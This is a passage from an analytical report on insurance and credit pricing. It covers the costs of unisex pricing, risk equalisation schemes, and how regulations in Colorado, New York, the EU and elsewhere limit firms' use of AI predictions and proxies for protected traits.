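Unisex pricing wasted at most 0.04% of retirement savings in this market in the main model, and between 0.10% and 0.14% when insurers could offer only annuities whose payments rose or fell at a constant rate. The waste was small partly because buying was compulsory, and Finkelstein and colleagues expect larger losses where it is voluntary. In *The welfare cost of unpriced heterogeneity in insurance markets*, Dardanoni and Li Donni (2016) found that risks not reflected in prices caused substantial inefficiency in two voluntary American markets, long-term care insurance and policies that supplement Medicare.

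### People who cost the same but want different cover

Even a well-subsidised common price can put people in the wrong plans. Suppose a generous health plan would cost an insurer $600 more than a basic one for a younger worker, who values the extra cover at $700, and $900 more for an older worker, who values it at $800. Only the younger worker should have the generous plan, because the older one values the extra cover at less than it costs. But any common extra charge low enough to attract the younger worker will attract the older one too. Charging the younger worker $650 extra and the older one $850 extra would put both in the right plan.

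In the standard model, people who cost the same to insure value insurance equally, so a suitable subsidy can lead everyone to the right plan at a single price. *Demand heterogeneity in insurance markets* (Geruso, 2017) shows that a single price can't do this when people with the same costs value insurance differently. At one large American employer, workers in their fifties were 50% more likely than those aged 18 to 29 to choose the more generous cover, even when both had the same expected medical spending. Women also valued cover differently from men at the same cost. Geruso estimates that the most efficient prices for the oldest workers would be about 2.4 times those for the youngest, and that under the best single price younger workers and men would have too little insurance.

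"Efficient" here means that people get cover when they would pay more for it than it costs to provide. Richer people can pay more, and Geruso's test does not separate differences in wealth from differences in caution. A lawmaker might therefore accept some of this inefficiency to keep prices equal. The figure of 2.4 also comes from one employer's plans, so it may not apply elsewhere.

Other models in which people differ in both risk and caution don't support a general conclusion about bans. Farinha Luz, Gottardi and Moreira, in *Risk Classification in Insurance Markets with Risk and Preference Heterogeneity*, find that letting insurers see a signal benefits almost every type of customer only if the signal meets a particular statistical condition. Olivella and Schroyen (2011), in *Multidimensional screening in a monopolistic insurance market*, study an insurer without rivals. If the average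 man and woman differ only in how cautious they are, letting this insurer treat the sexes differently may make some people better off and nobody worse off.

### Rules that keep a pool together

A ban is more likely to work if low risks can't leave the pool or buy much less cover. Dionne and Rothschild point out that a ban combined with compulsory purchase and a strict minimum level of cover can give everybody full insurance at one price, which protects them against both the loss and reclassification. Compulsory purchase alone is not enough. In simulations of the British annuity market, where savers had to buy an annuity, insurers could still undo much of the transfer by changing what they sold.

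In the first example, 250 of the 1,000 drivers are willing to pay no more than $290 for insurance. Compulsory insurance would leave each of them at least $10 worse off than having none. A subsidy of $10 per policy would keep them in the pool voluntarily and stop the price from rising to $333 for everybody else. It would cost taxpayers $10,000.

Neither measure stops insurers from competing for the customers who cost least to insure. Suppose all 1,000 drivers buy insurance, and one insurer has 600 low risks and 100 high risks, while its rival has 150 of each. The first insurer's average cost is $257 and the second's is $400, so the second can't survive at a common price of $300 however well it is run. Risk equalisation corrects this by moving money from insurers with a larger share of low risks to those with a larger share of high risks. Each insurer pays $100 into a fund for every low risk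 it covers and receives $300 for every high risk. The first insurer pays a net $30,000, which goes to the second, and both then have an average cost of $300.

The fund has to tell the two groups apart, so payments between insurers can still depend on a signal that they may not use in their prices. In the Netherlands, the regulator even uses facts that insurers can't see, according to *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets* (van de Ven, Hamstra and colleagues, 2022). The regulator also has to decide who should subsidise whom. The Dutch formula moves money between regions, while Switzerland equalises risks only within each canton.

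van Kleef, Reuser and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for ex-ante evaluation of the potential effects of risk equalization*, list Germany and Israel among the other countries with such systems for compulsory health insurance, and Australia and Ireland among those with systems for voluntary insurance. In a voluntary market, equalisation doesn't stop the premium from spiralling upwards, because a driver who costs $200 still pays $300 whichever insurer she chooses.

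Equalisation payments are based on predicted costs, and no existing formula predicts those costs fully. Regulators can partly make up for this by reimbursing some of what insurers actually spend. For example, each insurer might name in advance the 1% or 4% of its customers whose costs the fund will cover. That gives insurers less reason to avoid sick customers, but also less reason to control those customers' costs. When payments depend on diagnoses, insurers can also gain by having more conditions recorded.

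The Netherlands has been improving its formula since 1993, and in 2020 the government began a project to settle what the formula was meant to achieve. Insurers, researchers and officials could not agree, and they are still divided over whether it should take account of factors such as lifestyle, migration background and how readily people use medical care.

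## What should be expected of limits on firms' use of AI predictions?

Most rules on AI predictions in late 2026 forbid unfair outcomes or require firms to test, document and explain their models. Few ban firms from using a particular signal. Under the more common rules, a firm can usually keep charging costlier customers more, so low-risk customers have little new reason to leave. The effects of banning a signal are harder to predict, because AI changes who knows what about a customer's risk.

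### What the rules forbid

| Rule | In force | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, insurers' outside data and models | Since 2021, without a testing standard | Bans an outcome |
| New York, insurers' AI and outside data | Since 2024 | Bans an outcome and expects tests |
| US insurance commissioners' model bulletin | In about half the states by 2025 | Expects governance and documentation |
| Colorado, automated decisions in lending, hiring and other fields | From January 2027 | Requires disclosure and human review |
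| EU AI Act: credit scoring, life and health insurance, hiring | From December 2027 | Requires testing, documentation and oversight |
| EU AI Act: reading emotions at work | Since February 2025 | Bans a signal |
| EU consumer credit directive | Since November 2026 | Bans some signals |
| Illinois, AI in employment | Since January 2026 | Bans an outcome and one proxy |
| New York City, automated hiring tools | Since 2023 | Requires testing and disclosure |

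Colorado's insurance law, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021) in the Colorado Revised Statutes, sets a legal test for proxies. An insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses outside data, or a model built on them, and the data are correlated with a protected trait such as race or sex, people with that trait do worse as a result, and the harm "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs.

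The third condition seems to let an insurer keep a proxy whose effect is no larger than the difference in cost. In the earlier smoking example, women cost $67 more than men to insure on average, and they still paid $23 more under a model that left out sex, partly through the smoking proxy. If outside data produced the same figures, the insurer could argue that the price gap was well below the difference in cost.

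New York expects insurers to go further. Under its Department of Financial Services' Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (2024), an insurer should check whether a model disproportionately harms a protected group, then whether the harm has a legitimate, lawful and fair reason, and then whether a less discriminatory method would meet the insurer's needs. The discrimination-free price might count as such a method, since it cut the gap in the smoking example from $23 to $7. The commissioners' bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), is milder. It calls for each insurer to have a written programme for managing AI and encourages testing, but sets no pass mark.

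Colorado has made more progress on documentation and oversight than on testing. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires life, car and health insurers to keep an inventory of their outside data and models and put the board in charge of oversight. It requires them to look for discrimination by race only, although the law lists several other traits. A 2023 draft from the Division would have had life insurers estimate customers' race from their names and locations and then test for racial differences. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the state still had no testing standard in June 2026, when it excused insurers from reporting tests until it adopts one.

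For lending and hiring, Colorado replaced a broader AI law before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, doesn't ban firms from using any signal. A firm must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the firm has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can ask the firm to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human review the decision, but the firm doesn't have to correct a prediction or a score. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the old one's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. Insurers already covered by the 2021 law are treated as complying with the new law in their insurance business. Davis Wright Tremaine's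 *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the company xAI could delay the law's start.

The EU AI Act classes AI used for credit scoring, hiring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. Car insurance is not on the list. Firms may still use AI for the listed purposes, but must manage risks, check their data, keep records and provide human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission interprets the ban as covering recruitment.

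The EU's consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, bars lenders from using social network data or sensitive data, such as health records, to judge creditworthiness. Illinois bars employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and a published summary of the audit.

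### When only the firm knows the score

Customers can't act on an AI score they don't know, so banning it should cause little adverse selection. The Rothschild-Stiglitz example shows what the ban does instead. Each person has wealth of 100 and may lose 64 of it. The chance of loss is 10% for low risks and 40% for high risks. Suppose 20% of people are high risks, only insurers can tell who they are, and customers know only the average chance of 16%.

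If competing insurers are allowed to use the score, they charge low-risk customers 6.40 for full cover and high-risk customers 25.60. Under a ban, they charge everyone 10.24. Everyone still buys, because a customer who thinks she faces the average risk would pay up to 12.39. The ban therefore only redistributes money, with each low-risk customer paying 3.84 more than under risk-based prices and each high-risk customer paying 15.36 less.

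Barring insurers from using predictions can even increase the number of people with insurance. Without a ban, a high-risk customer who is quoted 25.60 may think the insurer is overcharging her, because she believes cover is worth only 12.39. If she refuses, she goes uninsured, although she would have paid up to 29.44 had she known her risk.

A dominant insurer has a reason to exaggerate the risk. Villeneuve found that a better-informed monopolist covers low risks better than high risks, and the example shows how this can happen. If customers believed whatever the insurer told them, it could tell a low-risk person that she was a high risk and sell her full cover for 29.44, a profit of 23.04. Customers should therefore distrust such a warning. The insurer can make it credible by selling supposed high risks so little cover that it would gain nothing by misleading a low risk:

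- Low risks get full cover for 7.84, which earns the insurer 1.44 each.
- High risks get only 3.4 of cover for 1.78. Selling this policy to a low risk would also earn 1.44, so the insurer has no reason to lie.

If a ban stops the insurer from using the score, its offer no longer reveals anything about the customer. It sells everybody full cover for 12.39. Among 100 customers, the 20 high risks gain about 341 in total and the 80 low risks lose about 364, measured in certainty equivalents. The insurer gains about 90. The low risks would be better off uninsured than paying that price, but they don't know it. This calculation compares the ban with only one possible outcome of an unregulated monopoly. If the insurer would have hidden its knowledge and charged everyone the same price without a ban, the ban would change nothing.

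### When customers have predictions too

Customers can also use AI to learn their own risk. A person can give a general-purpose model her medical records, and some cars and phone apps show drivers a safety score. If all the low-risk customers in the example learned their risk, they would refuse to pay more than 7.84 for full cover. An insurer that sold only full cover would then end up charging high-risk customers 25.60, as it would have without the ban.

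This can happen even if only some customers learn their risk. If 30% do, the low-risk customers among them leave and the price rises from 10.24 to 11.45. Customers who still believe they face the average risk will pay that price. Once about 45% know their risk, the break-even price passes 12.39, the most those customers will pay, and they leave too.

A ban on using a score may work at first and fail later without any change in the law. How long it works depends on how accurate customers' own predictions become, how many people use them and whether they act on the results. No published study appears to have measured any of these for general-purpose AI and insurance. The best evidence comes from genetics, where learning that they carried a dangerous variant made people much more likely to buy long-term care insurance. Accurate polygenic scores could have a similar effect in other markets.

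A rule on telematics, for example, could create this imbalance. Colorado counts driving data as outside data when car insurers use it. If a future rule kept insurers from using such data while drivers still saw their own safety scores, the safest drivers would know they were paying too much. They could then cut their optional cover or look for an insurer that rewards safe driving in some permitted way.

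### Distinctions that nobody has named

A list of banned variables works best when a firm's data come in named fields, such as sex or occupation. But foundation models can turn a photograph or a page of text into an embedding, a long row of numbers that a pricing model uses together. A single number in the row may not correspond to anything that could be listed. Blier-Wong reviews an earlier study in which embeddings of street-view images improved predictions of how often homes would have sewer backup and water damage claims.

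The same numbers can carry facts the insurer never meant to use. A picture taken to check a roof may also show expensive cars, and the wording of a claim note may reveal the writer's first language. To look for such leaks, Blier-Wong suggests trying to predict the protected attribute three times:

1. from the insurer's ordinary variables alone;
2. from the embedding alone;
3. from both together.

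The third attempt matters because a clue can be useless by itself. For example, a turn of phrase might be common among one language group in Denver and another in Miami, so a model could use it to infer a person's background only if it also had the person's city. If all three attempts fail, another method might still find the attribute. If one succeeds, the insurer still has to find out whether the attribute affects prices. Removing the whole embedding would not show this, because it would remove many other facts too.

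Lawmakers could list the data firms may use instead of the data they may not, as the Affordable Care Act does for health insurance prices. The EU's consumer credit directive partly follows this approach by tying credit checks to a person's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A permitted list keeps out new kinds of data, but it doesn't stop firms from extracting more information from the data already allowed. Blier-Wong describes a pricing study that turned existing policyholder fields into text, embedded the text with a language model and then fitted a standard claims model. The resulting model predicted claims better than the usual method, especially when there was little data, without using any new facts about policyholders. The same technique could make it easier for a model to use a protected attribute that the original fields already revealed.

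The limited scope of some rules is a simpler problem. Colorado's 2021 law applies to home insurers, but the regulation under it that requires insurers to list and oversee their models covers only life, car and health insurance. Home insurers therefore don't yet have to list models that use photographs of roofs to set prices.

### Auditing prices and taxing gaps

A regulator can avoid the problem of naming variables by testing the prices themselves. Huang and Hooker did this with 2017 quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, the same quotes they used to look for proxies. They tested whether prices were higher in mostly non-white zip codes than in other zip codes with the same average insurance losses, controlling for whether the zip code was in Chicago.

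They also shifted the burden of proof to the insurer. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no gap, so an insurer with too little data to establish one passes. Their test passes an insurer only if the whole range of plausible gaps lies within a set tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is $18.51 and an insurer's estimated gap is $10, with a plausible range from -$15 to $35. The ordinary test finds no problem, while theirs returns "insufficient information".

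All 34 insurers failed Huang and Hooker's test. People in mostly non-white zip codes faced premiums $34 to $158 a year higher than people in comparable areas. To pass, an insurer needed a gap below 5% of the average premium, a figure from Colorado's draft rules, and a price ratio within a looser band based on the 80% rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The result depends partly on the choice of threshold. The insurer with the smallest gap charged 9% more in mostly non-white areas, so it would have passed on the ratio alone. Because the data are so narrow, the study is better evidence that regulators could run such a test than that any one insurer broke a law.

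*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) simulates a tax instead of a ban. The model has 1,000 consumers in three income groups, and either two health insurers or five lenders. Each firm can charge each group a different price, but pays a higher tax on its profits the more unequally the groups buy from it. An AI system chose the tax rates to maximise after-tax profit multiplied by a fairness score, which is higher when similar shares of each group stay out of the market.

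| | Fairness | Share who stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance, no tax | 0.82 | 13.7% |
| Insurance, AI-designed tax | 0.90 | 12.1% |
| Credit, no tax | 0.66 | 17.3% |
| Credit, simple tax | 0.71 | 15.9% |
| Credit, AI-designed tax | 0.77 | 21.8% |

In the credit market, the AI-designed tax brought in more low-income borrowers but drove out more people from the other groups. The simple tax, which falls steadily as a firm becomes fairer, made the market less fair than the AI-designed tax did but left fewer people without credit. A market can score well on the fairness measure while excluding many people, as long as it excludes all groups equally. A cartel also scored as fairer than free competition in both markets, even though it left about a third of consumers without insurance and 40% without credit.

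The simulation provides little evidence about adverse selection, because everyone in an income group costs a given firm the same to serve. Its measure of welfare also leaves out what consumers gain from buying. But it shows how a rule that targets a gap between groups can close it by making some people worse off. Huang and Hooker cite related research in which firms that expected to face equal-outcome rules invested less in accurate models.

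Hardly anyone has measured what real AI rules have done. The best-known study, *Null Compliance* (2024), examines New York City's hiring law. Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. A missing report does not prove a violation, because employers can decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. Applicants can't infer much from a missing report either, since the employer may be hiding a bad result or may not use such software at all.

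Colorado's 2021 insurance law required the regulator to report to legislators any rate changes the law had caused. That duty expired in July 2025, before the oversight regulation applied to car and health insurers. Insurers' filings are confidential, so outside researchers can't easily measure the law's effect on rates themselves.

### Three rules compared

Earlier bans suggest four questions about any new one: whether customers know the barred information themselves, whether they can stay out of the market, whether firms have proxies for that information, and whether the rule applies to every competitor.

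| | Colorado: insurers' outside data | EU: lenders' use of social-network data | EU: reading emotions in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do customers know the signal? | Often the data, seldom the score | Their posts, but not what the posts predict | Not the score |
| Can they stay out? | Not easily from car insurance, but yes from life insurance | Yes | Yes, but most want the job |
| Do proxies exist? | Many | Bank and repayment records | Tests and the wording of answers |
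| Does it bind every rival? | All insurers in the covered lines | Consumer lenders, but not mortgage or business lenders | All employers in the EU |

Colorado's law should cause little adverse selection as long as insurers may still charge for differences in cost. This prediction comes from theory, since nobody has published a measurement. A strict limit on price gaps would have larger effects, because it might force insurers to give less weight to location or credit history. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) reported that drivers with poor credit paid an average of $1,020 a year for basic cover, compared with $592 for drivers with excellent credit. Evidence from Europe's unisex pricing suggests that a compulsory car insurance market would survive such a limit and that proxies would restore part of the gap. The effects on life insurance are harder to predict because people can go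 without it. Customers probably don't know what their shopping habits reveal about their lifespan, so barring insurers from using those data should cause less adverse selection than barring them from using a medical fact. This is an inference by analogy and has not been tested directly.

Barring lenders from reading borrowers' posts is unlikely to drive borrowers away, since they don't know whether the posts would have helped them. Lenders will rely more on bank and repayment records. When Chile deleted default records, the largest losses fell on reliable people with short borrowing histories, which is some evidence of who is affected when lenders lose information. Chile's case is only a loose analogy for social-network data, because Chile removed a strong signal that banks were using. If few European lenders relied on social-network data, the ban will change little.

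Employers barred from using emotion scores in hiring will probably put more weight on tests, experience and what applicants say. Similarly, after bans on credit checks, employers asked more often for degrees and experience. Whether applicants suffer depends on how accurate the scores were. The AI Act's preamble raises doubts about the scientific basis of such systems. If the scores are close to guesswork, employers lose nothing useful and no group of good applicants becomes harder to recognise. The prediction of little harm is therefore inferred from doubts about the scores' accuracy rather than from evidence on the ban itself.

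### Where the comparison breaks down

The theory of use bans assumes that the banned information is accurate. Banning an unreliable prediction removes errors, so it need not create a cross-subsidy. Requiring firms to correct data, check accuracy or review refusals can make prices follow risk more closely, whereas banning accurate information makes them follow it less closely.

Errors do more harm when rivals buy the same model. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 good borrower in 1,000 is refused by all three, but if they rely on the same faulty model, as many as 1 in 10 could be. Blier-Wong raises this concern about insurers and adds that changing vendors may not fix the problem, because the new vendor may use the same underlying model. He also notes that insurers can adapt a shared model in different ways, so its errors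 won't always lead to the same decisions. Limiting firms' reliance on the same model would protect customers without requiring any firm to ignore a true difference in risk.

Human review also aims to catch errors, but it may not work well. Huang and Hooker cite a study by Rhue in which people labelling emotions stayed close to an algorithm's biased scores even after being warned about its limits. Colorado tries to prevent this by requiring reviewers to look at the underlying evidence, have the authority to change the decision and not simply defer to the system.

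Unlike a fixed trait such as sex, a prediction can also be used to prevent losses. An insurer that spots a worn roof in an image could charge more, refuse cover or tell the owner to repair it. If the law banned only using the image to set prices, the insurer could still warn the owner, but it would have less reason to pay for the image. A ban on collecting the image would prevent both the pricing and the warning.

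A customer's sex and credit history are the same for every insurer, but an AI score depends on the model and can change when a vendor updates the model. Researchers can study a ban on one of these facts by comparing prices before and after the rule. For a ban on a kind of prediction, they would also have to separate the rule's effect from the effect of changes in the models, and they would need a record of what the models predicted before the ban.
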